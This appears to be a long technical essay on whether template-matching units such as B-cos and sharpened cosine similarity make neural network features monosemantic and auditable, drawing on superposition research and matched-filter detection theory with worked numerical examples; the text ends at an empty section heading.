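# Whether template-matching units make neural network features more monosemantic and auditable

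## Template-matching units and the problem of neurons with several meanings

A neural network is a stack of layers, and each layer is a row of small computing elements called units or neurons. A unit receives a list of numbers, the input vector x, and combines it with its weight vector w, a list of numbers that training has adjusted. People who want to know what a trained network is doing often start by looking for what makes a single unit respond. Sometimes they find a unit that responds to one thing, such as left-facing curves or the colour red, but often they find one that responds to several unrelated things. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) noted in *Toy Models of Superposition* that units with one clear meaning seem to be rare in large language models.

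Template-matching units, one proposed remedy for neurons with several meanings, respond strongly only when their input closely resembles their weight vector. Some researchers expect this restriction to give each unit one meaning and make the network easier to check. *COMIX* (2025), a paper on prototype explanations, already treats it as established that transformers with one type of template-matching unit learn features people can interpret.

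### What an ordinary unit measures

An ordinary unit computes a dot product. It multiplies each entry of x by the corresponding entry of w and adds up the results. Usually it then adds a constant, the bias, and applies an activation function such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Written geometrically, the dot product is

w·x = |w| |x| cos θ

where |w| and |x| are the lengths of the two vectors and θ is the angle between them. The cosine, or cosine similarity, is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. It is the only factor here that measures resemblance. The length of the input counts just as much.

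A unit with weights w = (1, 0) produces an output of 1 for the input (1, 0), which matches the weights exactly. The input (3, 4) points 53 degrees away from the weights, but its length is 5, so it produces an output of 3. The poor match produces three times the output of the perfect one. A threshold does not help, because any threshold low enough to let the perfect match through also lets (3, 4) through.

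Liu, Liu and colleagues (2018) objected to the dot product on these grounds in *Decoupled Networks*. In their view, the angle carries differences in meaning, the length carries variation within a class, and the dot product combines the two. Elhage and colleagues say an ordinary unit fires more when a stimulus matches its weight template better, which is true as long as the stimuli have the same length. Layer normalisation, a standard step in transformers, comes close to guaranteeing this by rescaling each activation vector to a roughly constant length, so the objection is much weaker for units directly after it.

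### Features, meanings and superposition

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as a text being in French or a picture containing a dog. Researchers usually model a feature as a direction in activation space, which has one axis for each unit of a layer. In this model, the layer's activations are the sum of the directions of all the features present, each scaled by that feature's strength. A unit is monosemantic if it responds to only one feature, and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated features. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds the causal condition that changing a polysemantic unit's activation must also shift the network's behaviour on each of those features.

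These definitions depend on what counts as a feature. Elhage and colleagues count "cat" and "car" as features and "cat plus car" as a mixture, but they found no definition of a feature that fully satisfied them. They lean towards defining it as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a unit, and they admit that this is slightly circular. Any finding that a unit has one meaning depends on the same uncertain definition.

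The most popular explanation of polysemantic units is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has units. A layer with m units can have at most m directions at right angles to one another, so with more than m features, some of their directions must overlap. The detector for one feature then also responds partly to others, which is called interference. Interference does little harm when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, because two overlapping features then seldom occur together.

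Polysemantic units do not prove that superposition is present, and two features in two dimensions are enough to show why. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, drew the case, and Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, spell it out. Let unit 1 output the strength of feature 1, which we can write f1, and let unit 2 output f2. Both units are monosemantic. Now rotate the arrangement by 45 degrees:

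unit 1 = 0.71 f1 + 0.71 f2

unit 2 = −0.71 f1 + 0.71 f2

Each unit now responds to both features, so both units are polysemantic. But there is no superposition, because the two feature directions are still at right angles and the features don't interfere with each other. Subtracting 0.71 times unit 2 from 0.71 times unit 1 gives f1, whatever the value of f2.

With a third feature, the three directions can share a plane at 120 degrees to one another, so each pair has a cosine of −0.5. When only feature 2 is present, at strength 1, the linear detector for feature 1 outputs −0.5 instead of 0. Rotation cannot remove this error because it doesn't change the angles between features. A ReLU can, because the error is negative, but only when one feature is present at a time. If all three are present at equal strength, their contributions cancel, and the layer's activations are the same as for an empty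 input.

Superposition implies polysemantic units, because when a network represents more features than it has units, at least one unit must carry more than one feature. But Barez and colleagues warn against inferring superposition from polysemantic units, citing 2024 work by Lecomte and colleagues in which polysemantic units arose even though there were enough units for each feature to have its own.

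How much a redesigned unit can help depends on why neurons have several meanings. If the features have only rotated away from the units' axes, a design that encourages them to line up again could give each feature its own unit without reducing capacity. An activation function that acts on each unit separately already encourages this somewhat. Elhage and colleagues call the result a privileged basis and stress that it does not guarantee alignment. But if there are more features than units, no arrangement can give every feature its own unit.

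### Four units that match templates

The B-cos unit rescales its weights to length 1 and outputs

|x| |cos θ|^B sgn(cos θ)

where sgn keeps the sign and B is the alignment exponent. At B = 1 this is a plain dot product with unit-length weights. For inputs of a fixed length, the output falls to half its maximum at an angle of 60 degrees when B = 1, at 45 degrees when B = 2 and at about 21 degrees when B = 10. It can never exceed |x|, and it reaches |x| only when input and weights point the same way.

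Moritz Böhle, Mario Fritz and Bernt Schiele introduced the unit under the name B-cos in 2022. *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers*, the extended version by Böhle, Singh and colleagues (2023), explains why such units should be readable. For a given input, training can increase a B-cos unit's output only by turning its weights towards that input, whereas it can also increase an ordinary unit's output by lengthening the weights. Training should therefore produce B-cos weights that resemble what the unit detects, which Böhle and colleagues call "angular prototypes". The formula is older. They acknowledge that their unit at B = 2 is the same as one in *Decoupled Networks*, although Liu and colleagues aimed for accuracy and robustness, not interpretability.

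Sharpened cosine similarity removes the length of the input almost entirely:

sgn(w·x) (|w·x| / ((|x| + q) |w|))^p

Here p is the alignment exponent and q is a small positive constant. Luo, Zhan and colleagues (2017), in *Cosine Normalization*, had already replaced the dot product with the bare cosine to keep the inputs to the activation function bounded. The sharpened version goes back to Brandon Rohrer, who wrote in a Twitter thread on 24 February 2020 that networks use convolution (the dot product, slid across an image) as a feature detector but that "it's pretty bad at detecting features" (quoted in Weights & Biases' *Sharpened Cosine Similarity in JAX*). However, for a known signal in white noise, the linear detector with the best signal-to-noise ratio is the matched filter, which is a dot product with a copy of the signal. Rohrer's chronology on e2eml.school lists nothing between that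 thread and January 2022, when a burst of implementations began. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Sharpened Cosine Similarity*, then tested the unit more systematically and looked for benefits including interpretability.

The neural-matter unit, which Bouhsine (2026), in *No More DeLuLu*, proposed, combines angle with distance:

(w·x)² / (|w − x|² + e)

The numerator grows with alignment, and the denominator grows as the input moves away from the weights. At x = w the output is |w|⁴/e, which is large when the constant e is small. As an input gets longer in a fixed direction, the output approaches |w|² cos² θ, so length alone cannot increase it without limit.

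Radial basis units use only the distance between the input x and the template w, not the angle. The usual choice is a Gaussian, which in its simplest form outputs exp(−|x − w|²). Bouhsine points out that the values of such functions shrink exponentially towards zero as the number of dimensions rises, because typical squared distances keep growing. Distance-based matching is still used in prototypical-part networks, which classify an image by comparing pieces of it with learned examples. *Cosine Similarity is Almost All You Need (for Prototypical-Part Models)*, by Moffett, Willard and colleagues, replaces the distance in these networks with an angle.

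The table gives the output of each unit for w = (1, 0), with B = p = 2 and q = e = 0.1.

| Input x | Length | cos θ | Ordinary unit | B-cos | Sharpened cosine | Neural-matter | Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.83 | 10 | 1 |
| (3, 0) | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0.94 | 2.20 | 0.02 |
| (3, 4) | 5 | 0.6 | 3 | 1.80 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.00 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
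| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.14 |
| (−1, 0) | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −0.83 | 0.24 | 0.02 |

The B-cos unit still gives a higher output for the long, poorly matched input (3, 4) than for the template itself, at 1.80 against 1. Raising B to 4 lowers the output for (3, 4) to 0.65. But length remains a factor in the formula, so for any fixed B and any angle short of 90 degrees, a long enough input will produce a higher output than the template. Sharpened cosine similarity avoids this problem and uses q to limit the opposite one. Without q, an input of almost no length, which may be only noise, would count as a perfect match if it happened to point in the template's direction. Liu and colleagues raised this objection against units that depend only on the angle.

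The units disagree more fundamentally in the row for (3, 0), which is the template at three times the strength. The two cosine-based units treat it as a full match, while the neural-matter unit's output drops from 10 to 2.20 and the Gaussian unit's falls almost to zero. If a network encodes the strength of a feature as length along a direction, as the standard model assumes, a unit that measures distance will miss the feature when it is strongest. The units also differ on the template's opposite, (−1, 0). B-cos and sharpened cosine similarity give a strong negative output, while the neural-matter unit gives a weak positive one because squaring discards the sign.

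### Reading features from a finished network

Most current work leaves the units as they are and looks for features afterwards, usually with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a small separate network trained to approximate a layer's activations as a combination of a few entries from a dictionary, which has many more entries than the layer has units. Its encoder turns the activation vector into a long list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder multiplies each nonzero number by the corresponding dictionary direction and adds up the results. In the original version, training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on the sum of the numbers' absolute values; later versions keep only the k largest numbers instead. A dictionary entry together with its activation is called a latent, and researchers hope that latents will be monosemantic where units are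 not. Barez and colleagues report that many are, or at least more so than units, but also that training the same SAE from a different random start often reproduces fewer than half of its features. Latents can also miss cases that fit their apparent meaning. For example, a latent for words beginning with S may not activate on "short" because a latent specific to that word activates instead.

### Three claims to keep apart

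Advocates of template-matching units promise that each unit will respond to a narrower range of inputs, have a single meaning and perform a computation that an outsider can trace. The small cases above are enough to show that these are separate properties.

Unit 1 of the rotated pair has the weights (0.71, 0.71) and responds to both features. If we make it a B-cos unit and raise B from 1 to 6, its response to either feature alone falls from 0.71 to 0.125, while its response to both together stays at 1.41. The unit is now far more selective, but it selects for two unrelated features occurring together.

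A unit can have a single meaning without responding narrowly. Before the rotation, unit 1 was an ordinary unit with weights (1, 0) that output f1 regardless of f2. Sharpening makes this unit worse because its output then depends on feature 2 as well. At B = 2, the output is 1 when feature 1 is present alone, 0.71 when feature 2 is present at the same strength, and 0.32 when feature 2 is three times as strong. If sharper units do end up with single meanings, the reason must be how training sets their weights, which cannot be determined from a formula.

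Tracing a computation means finding an attribution, which divides the output into amounts credited to parts of the input or to internal features. An ordinary dot product without a bias divides easily because it is already a sum with one term for each input entry. This is true even when the unit is polysemantic. The rotated unit's output, for example, divides exactly between its two features. A B-cos unit can be divided in the same way because it is a dot product multiplied by a single scaling factor, and Böhle and colleagues use this to summarise a whole network as one linear map for each input. A Gaussian unit is a product of one factor per entry, so it has no comparable division into a sum, however narrow its response. A feature is auditable if an outsider can check what it responds to and how much it contributes to an output. It therefore needs both a clear meaning and a traceable computation,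 and a narrow response is at best a way to achieve them.

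## What matched-filter theory predicts

Radar and radio engineers worked out the matched filter decades ago. The filter is a dot product, so its theory is a good test of Rohrer's complaint. A closely related variant divides by the length of the input vector, as cosine-based units do. The better choice depends on what the detector's designer knows about the noise.

### The best linear detector for a known signal

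Suppose the input is x = s a + n, where a is a known signal of length 1, s is its strength and n is noise. The noise is white, meaning that its entries are uncorrelated and all have the same variance σ². A linear detector with weights w then outputs

w·x = s (w·a) + w·n

The first term comes from the signal. The second is random, with mean 0 and variance σ²|w|². The signal-to-noise ratio is the square of the first term divided by the variance of the second:

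SNR = s² (w·a)² / (σ² |w|²) = (s²/σ²) cos² θ

Here θ is the angle between the weights and the signal. The length of the weights cancels, because longer weights amplify signal and noise equally. The signal-to-noise ratio is highest when w and a are parallel, so the best weights are a copy of the signal at any scale. This follows from the Schwarz inequality, by which |w·a| can equal |w||a| only for parallel vectors. Weights 45 degrees away from the signal lose half of the ratio, and weights 60 degrees away lose three quarters. *Understanding the Basis of Graph Convolutional Neural Networks* (Stanković and Mandic, 2021) uses the same inequality to derive the filter for signals on graphs.

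The engineer compares the filter's output with a threshold to decide whether the signal is present. A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but more misses. If the noise is white and Gaussian, no other detector, linear or not, misses fewer signals at the same false-alarm rate.

Matched-filter theory gives a reason to align the weights with the signal. A template-matching unit does something different, making its output depend on the angle between the weights and the whole input, including noise.

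### When the noise level is unknown

Measuring that second angle is useful when σ is unknown. If σ is 1 and the threshold is 3, pure noise exceeds the threshold 0.13% of the time. If σ then doubles, noise exceeds it 6.7% of the time, about fifty times as often.

Dividing by the length of the input cures this. Kraut and Scharf (1999), in *The CFAR Adaptive Subspace Detector is a Scale-Invariant GLRT*, analyse a family of detectors with a constant false alarm rate (CFAR). For white noise, the test statistic is

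cos² θ = (a·x)² / (|a|² |x|²)

where θ is now the angle between the input and the template. White Gaussian noise has no preferred direction, so the angle between pure noise and the template has the same distribution at every noise level. In N dimensions, the squared cosine averages 1/N however loud the noise is. A single threshold therefore gives the same rate of false alarms everywhere.

Kraut and Scharf also write the statistic as F/(F + 1), where F is proportional to the input's energy along the template divided by its energy at right angles to the template. The signal lies along the template, so everything at right angles to it must be noise, and the detector can estimate the noise level from the input it is testing. Among detectors whose output doesn't change when the input is rescaled or the part at right angles is rotated, this one has the highest detection rate for a given false-alarm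 rate. Friedlander and Scharf (1994) proved this kind of optimality for a general class of detection problems in *Matched subspace detectors*.

With p = 2 and q = 0, the magnitude of sharpened cosine similarity is exactly the squared-cosine statistic from detection theory. When the engineer also knows the signal's sign, Kraut and Scharf's version uses the plain cosine and replaces negative values with zero, which is equivalent to a cosine unit followed by a ReLU. The B-cos unit's false-alarm rate, by contrast, still depends on the noise level, because doubling the noise doubles |x| and therefore the output.

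The assumption that everything at right angles to the template is noise is weak for neural networks, because in a hidden layer much of it will be other features. A strong unrelated feature lowers the cosine just as louder noise would, but gives no reason to doubt that the template's own feature is present.

### Convolutional networks as banks of matched filters

*Convolutional Neural Networks Demystified* (Stanković and Mandic, 2021) interprets a convolutional layer as a bank of matched filters, one for each pattern, in which the largest output identifies the pattern and its location. A ReLU preserves this result as long as the largest output is positive. But the comparison is fair only if all templates have the same energy, since doubling a template's norm doubles all its outputs. B-cos units meet this condition because their weight vectors have norm 1.

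Li, Zhao and colleagues (2022) tested the idea on handwritten digits in *Demystifying CNNs for Images by Matched Filters*. Their one-layer network had ten kernels (the weight vectors of a convolutional layer), each the average of all training images of one digit. Without any training, it classified 57% of the test images correctly, where guessing would give about 10%. Most of its errors involved the digit 8. Li and colleagues suspect that the average 8 correlates strongly with the other digits, which breaks the assumption of independent noise. Training moved the kernels away from the averages and raised accuracy to 90%, compared with 89% for a network trained from random kernels.

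*Mad Max* (Balestriero and Baraniuk, 2018) applies the idea to whole networks. It shows that a network made of linear layers, ReLUs and max-pooling computes each class's score as the dot product of the input with a template, plus a bias. The templates change from input to input. In an idealised network with enough capacity, trained on inputs of length 1 with a limit on the size of the templates, the best template for the correct class is a scaled copy of the input, and the templates for the wrong classes are negative copies. A close match between input and template can therefore indicate memorisation.

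Balestriero and Baraniuk also checked how much of the classification the dot products account for. They trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with and without biases and batch normalisation (which recentres and rescales activations). A network with neither classified 76.0% of test images correctly by template matching alone. A network with both reached 80.6%, but this fell to 34.6% when they left the bias term out of the prediction. So the templates of a network with the usual biases and batch normalisation can be a poor guide to its decisions. Böhle and colleagues avoid this problem by designing B-cos networks without biases.

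A larger gap in the matched-filter account is that the theory starts from a specified signal, and nobody specifies one for a hidden unit. The weights (0.71, 0.71) from the rotated pair are the perfect matched filter for two unrelated features that occur together at equal strength, and judged by signal-to-noise ratio, this combination is as good a signal as any other. Balestriero and Baraniuk also point out that many errors in practice come from changes in rotation, position, occlusion and lighting, which white Gaussian noise describes poorly.

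### What an exponent changes

For inputs of the same length L, a B-cos unit with fixed weights outputs L |cos θ|^B sgn(cos θ). This output increases with cos θ, so the unit ranks the inputs in the same order at every B.

Raising B also leaves the unit's ability to detect anything unchanged. Every threshold at B = 1 has an exact counterpart at any other B. For inputs of length 1, a threshold of 0.8 at B = 1 accepts the same inputs as a threshold of 0.64 at B = 2 or 0.107 at B = 10, so the hits and false alarms are identical. The response curve narrows only in the sense that a fixed fraction of the maximum corresponds to a higher cosine. Raising B therefore improves measures of selectivity based on the size of responses but does not change those based on their order.

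The exponent B can change the ranking of inputs that differ in length. For positive cosines, ranking inputs by |x| cos^B θ is the same as ranking them by |x|^(1/B) cos θ. At B = 1 this is the matched filter's ranking. As B grows, length matters less and the ranking approaches that of the cosine test. For example, the long, poorly matched input (3, 4) outranks the template (1, 0) until B reaches about 3.15. Intermediate values of B are therefore a compromise between the matched filter, which is the detector for a known noise level, and the cosine test, which is the detector for an unknown one.

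When two units with weights of length 1 receive the same input, |x| cancels from the ratio of their outputs. If one unit's output is r times the other's at B = 1, it is r^B times the other's at exponent B. Raising B therefore increases any existing relative difference but cannot create one, and the unit with the largest output is the same at every B.

Suppose a single feature is active, and the cosine between its direction and that of another feature's unit is 0.3. If the units are ordinary ones with weights of length 1, the other unit responds at 0.3 times the output of the correct unit. At B = 2 this falls to 0.09. This reduction in interference is the best case for an exponent on fixed weights.

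The same rule works against the correct unit when interference from several features adds up. Suppose four features with orthogonal directions are each active at strength 1, and the direction of a fifth, absent feature overlaps with each of theirs by 0.3. The dot product for the absent feature is 4 × 0.3 = 1.2, compared with 1 for each feature that is present. Setting B = 2 makes this error worse by raising the ratio from 1.2 to 1.44.

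The halfway unit from the rotated pair responds equally to its two features at every B, so raising B doesn't make it selective for either one. Its output is 2^(−B/2) for either feature alone and √2 for both together, so its response to the pair is 2^((B+1)/2) times its response to either one. Raising B does make a unit more selective if its weights are already closer to one feature. A unit whose weights lie 30 degrees from feature 1 and 60 degrees from feature 2 responds 1.7 times as strongly to feature 1 as to feature 2 at B = 1, 3 times at B = 2 and 27 times at B = 6.

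When B is greater than 1, even a unit whose weights perfectly match a feature responds less to it as more features become active. Suppose k features are active at strength 1, all at right angles to one another. The input has length √k, and its cosine with each feature's direction is 1/√k. The matching unit's output is √k × k^(−B/2), or k^((1−B)/2). At B = 1 this is 1 regardless of k. At B = 2 with 25 active features, it is 0.2.

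| B | Response to the pair, relative to either feature alone | Correct unit's output with 25 features active | Response to one active feature at an overlap of 0.3, relative to the correct unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 2.83 | 0.2 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 5.66 | 0.008 | 0.0081 |
| 6 | 11.3 | 0.00032 | 0.00073 |

All 25 correct units shrink by the same factor, so a later rescaling could restore them. But someone reading a single unit at B = 2 can't tell whether an output of 0.2 means that the feature is present at full strength among 24 others or alone at a fifth of its strength. Sharpened cosine similarity divides by the input's length once more, so with p = 2 and q close to 0, each correct unit's output falls to 0.04 when all 25 features are present.

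### When a copy of the signal is the wrong template

A copy of the signal is the best set of weights only if the rest of the input is white noise. This condition fails in code-division mobile-phone systems, where many users share one channel. Each user transmits on their own signature vector, and the receiver gets the sum of all the transmissions plus noise. If the signatures overlap, a filter matched to one user also responds to the others. The standard model of a layer's activations has the same form, with features in place of users.

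Lupas and Verdú, in *Linear Multiuser Detectors for Synchronous Code-Division Multiple-Access Channels*, studied linear receivers for this situation. Their decorrelator gives each user weights at right angles to all the other users' signatures. For two features with directions a₁ and a₂ and a cosine of 0.3, the decorrelating weights for feature 1 are 1.10 a₁ − 0.33 a₂. These weights give exactly 1 for feature 1 and exactly 0 for feature 2, but the noise variance is 10% higher than with a₁ as the weights. They point 17 degrees away from a₁. At a cosine of 0.9, they would point 64 degrees away, and the noise variance would be 5.3 times as high as with a₁.

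Cancellation removes interference completely, whereas an exponent only shrinks it. But a layer with more features than dimensions cannot cancel all interference for every feature, as the example of three directions at 120 degrees showed. Some nonlinearity has to suppress the remaining interference, and an exponent is one option.

Correlated noise has the same effect as overlapping signals. If R is the noise's covariance matrix, the weights with the best signal-to-noise ratio are proportional to R⁻¹a, which is proportional to the signal a only in special cases such as white noise. Kraut and Scharf apply a linear transformation that whitens the noise, then measure the cosine between the transformed input and the transformed template. A template-matching unit receives unwhitened input unless an earlier layer happens to whiten it.

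Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, distinguish the filter, the weights that extract a signal, from the pattern, the direction in which the signal appears in the data. In their simplest example, one channel records a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and a second records only the heartbeat. The best filter is (1, −1), which subtracts the heartbeat. It gives both channels equally large weights, although the second contains none of the brain signal, so a large weight does not show that a channel contains the signal.

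The next example has two classes that differ only in the first channel, so the pattern is (1, 0). The noise in the two channels has variances of 1.02 and 0.15 and a covariance of −0.30. The best filter is proportional to (1, 2), with twice as much weight on the uninformative second channel. Its output has a correlation of 0.92 with the class, compared with 0.83 for the first channel alone. The filter points 63 degrees away from the pattern, so its weights don't show what the signal looks like, and forcing them to match the signal would reduce accuracy.

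The pattern can still be recovered from the weights, but this also requires input data. For a single output, the pattern is proportional to the covariance between each input channel and the output, which equals the covariance matrix of the inputs multiplied by the weights. In the second example, that matrix has variances of 3.27 and 0.15 once the difference between the classes is included. Multiplying it by (1, 2) gives (2.67, 0), which points along the true pattern. Haufe and colleagues note that filter and pattern agree only if the channels are uncorrelated, which they hardly ever are in real brain recordings. Strictly, the channels with nonzero weights must also have equal variances.

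The noise in image networks' activations does not seem to be white. *Learning how to explain neural networks* (Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues, 2017) calls structured interference a distractor and shows that, in a linear model, it largely determines the direction of the weights. The weights must rotate with the distractor to keep cancelling it, but if the signal rotates, a linear model with two inputs only has to rescale its weights. If white noise replaces the distractor, the smallest weights that give the right output point along the signal, so a penalty on large weights favours a template.

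Kindermans and colleagues tested which case applies in practice using VGG-16, a convolutional network trained on a large collection of photographs. For each unit, they estimated the part of the input that carried the signal, subtracted it, and measured how well a linear readout of the remainder could still predict the unit's output. The better the estimate, the less the remainder should predict. The weight direction did reasonably well in the first layer, but in higher layers it was not much better than a random direction. Directions computed from the covariance of inputs and outputs did far better in every layer. The weights in the higher layers of an ordinary network are therefore a poor guide to what a unit detects.

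The B-cos exponent works poorly with weights that cancel interference. If a B-cos unit's weights are the heartbeat filter, (1, −1), rescaled to length 1, and the brain signal has strength 1, the output at B = 1 is 0.71 with or without a heartbeat. At B = 2, the output is 0.5 without a heartbeat but 0.1 with a heartbeat of strength 3, because the heartbeat lengthens the input and turns it away from the weights. Weights that copy the brain signal's pattern, (1, 0), are worse because, at B = 2, a heartbeat of strength 3 with no brain signal produces 2.1, while the brain signal alone produces 1.

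### What training can do with an exponent

By these calculations, an exponent can't give a fixed unit a single meaning, so any such gain has to come from what the weights learn in training. Böhle and colleagues also rely on training in their answer to Kindermans and colleagues. They want it to turn the weights into patterns, rather than recovering patterns from a finished network.

They illustrate the idea with two small two-dimensional classification problems that have the same cluster of positive examples but different examples to reject. At B = 1 the best weights differ considerably between the two problems, because a linear classifier's weights describe the boundary between the classes. At high B the best weights are the same in both problems and point towards the positive cluster. They are then a template for that cluster, though the cluster may not correspond to a single feature.

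As a simplified case, suppose two features are at right angles, equally common and never present together, and training chooses the weights that give a B-cos unit the highest average output. Weights along one feature give an average of 0.5 at every B, because the unit responds fully to half of the inputs and not at all to the rest. Weights halfway between the features give 2^(−B/2), which is 0.71 at B = 1, 0.5 at B = 2 and 0.125 at B = 6. Training would therefore choose the mixture when B is below 2 and a single feature when B is above 2. At B = 2, every direction between the features gives the same average, because cos² and sin² add up to 1.

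The preference for single features depends on how often the features occur together. If half of the inputs contain both features and the rest contain one or the other, halfway weights again have the higher average at B = 6, 0.77 against 0.34 for single-feature weights. Real training also minimises a loss over many units at once, so the result will depend on competition between templates and on whether training favours superposition.

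## What small trained models show about superposition

It is hard to tell when training favours superposition in a large network, because nobody has a complete list of the network's features. Elhage and colleagues built a model small enough that they could choose its features and read the learned directions straight from the weights.

### Features squeezed through a bottleneck

The model's input x is a list of n numbers, one for each feature. Each number is 0 with a probability called the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. A weight matrix W compresses the list into m hidden numbers, with m smaller than n, and the transpose of the same matrix expands them back into n outputs. Column i of W, written wᵢ, is therefore the direction of feature i in the hidden layer. The linear version of the model outputs

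WᵀWx + b

where b is a list of biases. The other version passes this result through a ReLU. Training minimises the squared difference between output and input, with each feature's error multiplied by an importance I, which stands for how much the feature would matter in a real task.

With 20 features and five hidden dimensions, the linear version kept the five most important features at right angles and dropped the other 15, whatever the sparsity. The ReLU version did the same when features were dense. As features became sparser, it stored more of them than it had dimensions, and the less important features were the first to share dimensions. A model with five features and two hidden dimensions stored two features at right angles when features were dense. At 80% sparsity it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon.

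Elhage and colleagues trained a small model to represent two features with one hidden dimension, varying sparsity and the second feature's importance. The model either ignored the second feature, gave it the whole dimension, or represented both features in that dimension, and the shifts between these outcomes were abrupt. The two features shared the dimension only when they were sparse. The researchers suspect that some of the regular geometry they found is specific to the toy model.

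### Why a ReLU makes shared directions cheap

For the linear version, the loss is roughly

Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − |wᵢ|²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ (wⱼ·wᵢ)²

The first sum falls as the model represents more features. The second is the cost of interference, and in a linear model it is always high enough to make extra features not worth storing. In the ReLU version, when a single feature is active at strength 1, the second sum becomes

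Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ ReLU(wⱼ·wᵢ + bⱼ)²

Negative overlaps now cost nothing, and a negative bias makes small positive overlaps free as well.

Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, in which two features, f1 and f2, share one dimension by pointing in opposite directions. Each is independently present with probability p, always at strength 1. The hidden value is f1 − f2. Applying a ReLU to this value and to its negative recovers both features, except when both are present and cancel. The expected squared error is 2p². Storing only the first feature gives an error of p, so sharing is better whenever p is below one half. At p = 0.05, the error is 0.005 with sharing and 0.05 without. A linear readout of the shared dimension recovers only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are.

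Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, calculated how many features can be active before this kind of readout fails. Their features are either present or absent, and the readout succeeds if exactly the right outputs are above zero. With n features that occur at random and have well-spread directions in m dimensions, it almost always succeeds for up to about m/log n active features. If it has to succeed for every possible combination, the limit is only about √m. For example, 50 directions in 25 dimensions can be arranged so that every pair overlaps by 1/7 in absolute value. Success is then guaranteed for any three active features, although the paper also shows a set of six that the readout recovers. The proofs use small negative biases, much like those that trained toy models learn.

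### What an exponent would do to the pentagon

None of these models has template-matching units, so the effect of an exponent can only be inferred from their geometry. Suppose each feature of the pentagon has a B-cos output unit with weights along its direction, followed by a ReLU. When one feature is active at strength 1, the units for its two neighbours, 72 degrees away, each output 0.309 if B = 1. At B = 2 this false response falls to 0.095, and its squared error falls from about 0.095 to 0.009. The other two units, at 144 degrees, have negative outputs, which the ReLU sets to zero.

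For features that occur alone, an exponent suppresses interference better than a bias does. If the active feature's strength is random between 0 and 1, the squared error over all five outputs averages 0.064 at B = 1 with no bias. The best combination of a bias and longer weights lowers it to about 0.016 but erases weak features along with the interference. Setting B = 2 lowers it to 0.006, because a B-cos unit's output for a lone feature equals the feature's strength.

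Even without a ReLU, raising the exponent B can make sharing dimensions between features more accurate than dropping some of them. Suppose exactly one of the five features is active at strength 1, there are no biases, and the outputs can be rescaled freely. At B = 1, the pentagon has an expected squared error of 0.6, the same as storing two features and dropping three. At B = 2, the pentagon's error falls to 0.47, while the error from dropping three features stays at 0.6.

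Sharper units could therefore encourage superposition. Like the ReLU, they reduce the error caused by overlapping directions, and the toy models pack in more features when that error is smaller. The effect should be weaker in networks where biases already suppress most of the interference. B-cos networks have no biases, so they rely more on the exponent to suppress it.

The saving disappears when features often occur together. When two non-neighbouring features are active, their sum points exactly in the direction of the absent feature between them. The absent feature's unit responds at 0.618 for every B, while the units for the two present features each respond at 0.191 when B = 1 and at 0.059 when B = 2. The table gives squared errors for the pentagon with a ReLU and no biases, summed over the five units. The last column averages over all ten pairs.

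| B | False response of a neighbour | Error, one feature at random strength | Error, two features at strength 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.309 | 0.064 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 0.095 | 0.006 | 1.08 |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.00006 | 1.27 |

### When matching favours a single feature

The opposing argument is that training that rewards large outputs turns a B-cos unit towards a single feature when B is above 2 and features occur separately.

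An exponent on the units that read a layer reduces the penalty for crowding features into that layer, while an exponent on the layer's own units increases the penalty for one unit carrying two features. In a deep network, the same units read one layer and make up the next, so the net effect depends on the circumstances.

If there are at least as many units as useful features, having features share units gains nothing, and the matching argument should hold. If features outnumber units, are sparse and all matter to the task, some units have to represent several features, and less harmful interference makes it worthwhile to represent more. The disadvantage of a mixed unit also depends on what follows it. At B = 6, a unit halfway between two features responds to either alone at only 0.125, but a later layer that can multiply by eight restores the signal. B-cos units can't amplify the signal this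 way because their weights have a fixed length, although a normalisation layer could.

Scherlis and colleagues provide some evidence on powers, using a model whose units square their dot products. They describe sharing with a quantity called capacity, the fraction of a dimension that a feature occupies:

Cᵢ = |wᵢ|⁴ / Σⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)²

Capacity is 1 for a feature at right angles to all others, 0.5 for each of two opposite features of equal length, and 0.4 for each feature in the pentagon. The capacities of all features add up to at most the number of dimensions. Training should allocate capacity where it lowers the loss most, so the most important features each get a full dimension, the least important get none, and those in between may share dimensions.

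Whether any features share dimensions depends on their kurtosis, which is the average fourth power of a feature with mean 0 and variance 1. At a kurtosis of 3 or less, each feature gets a full dimension or none. Sharing becomes worthwhile above 3. If a feature is present with probability p and then takes a random value between −a and a, its kurtosis is 1.8/p, so sharing can start when p is below 0.6. At p = 0.1 the kurtosis is 18, and features can share dimensions even if their importance differs by a factor of up to 8.5.

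Squaring therefore does not prevent superposition. This result doesn't isolate the effect of an exponent, because the units square a dot product with weights of any length, and the task itself was to compute a weighted sum of squared features. When Scherlis and colleagues replaced the squares with ReLUs or GeLUs (a smooth relative of the ReLU), they changed the task to match, and the pattern of sharing stayed broadly the same.

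The shared features in this model also form one large group, so each spreads over many units under any rotation of the axes. In the model of Elhage and colleagues, features tend to form small groups, such as opposite pairs, and a suitable rotation can confine each group to a few units. Two layers can therefore have equally crowded feature directions but differ in how many features each unit represents.

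### Monosemantic units that read a crowded layer

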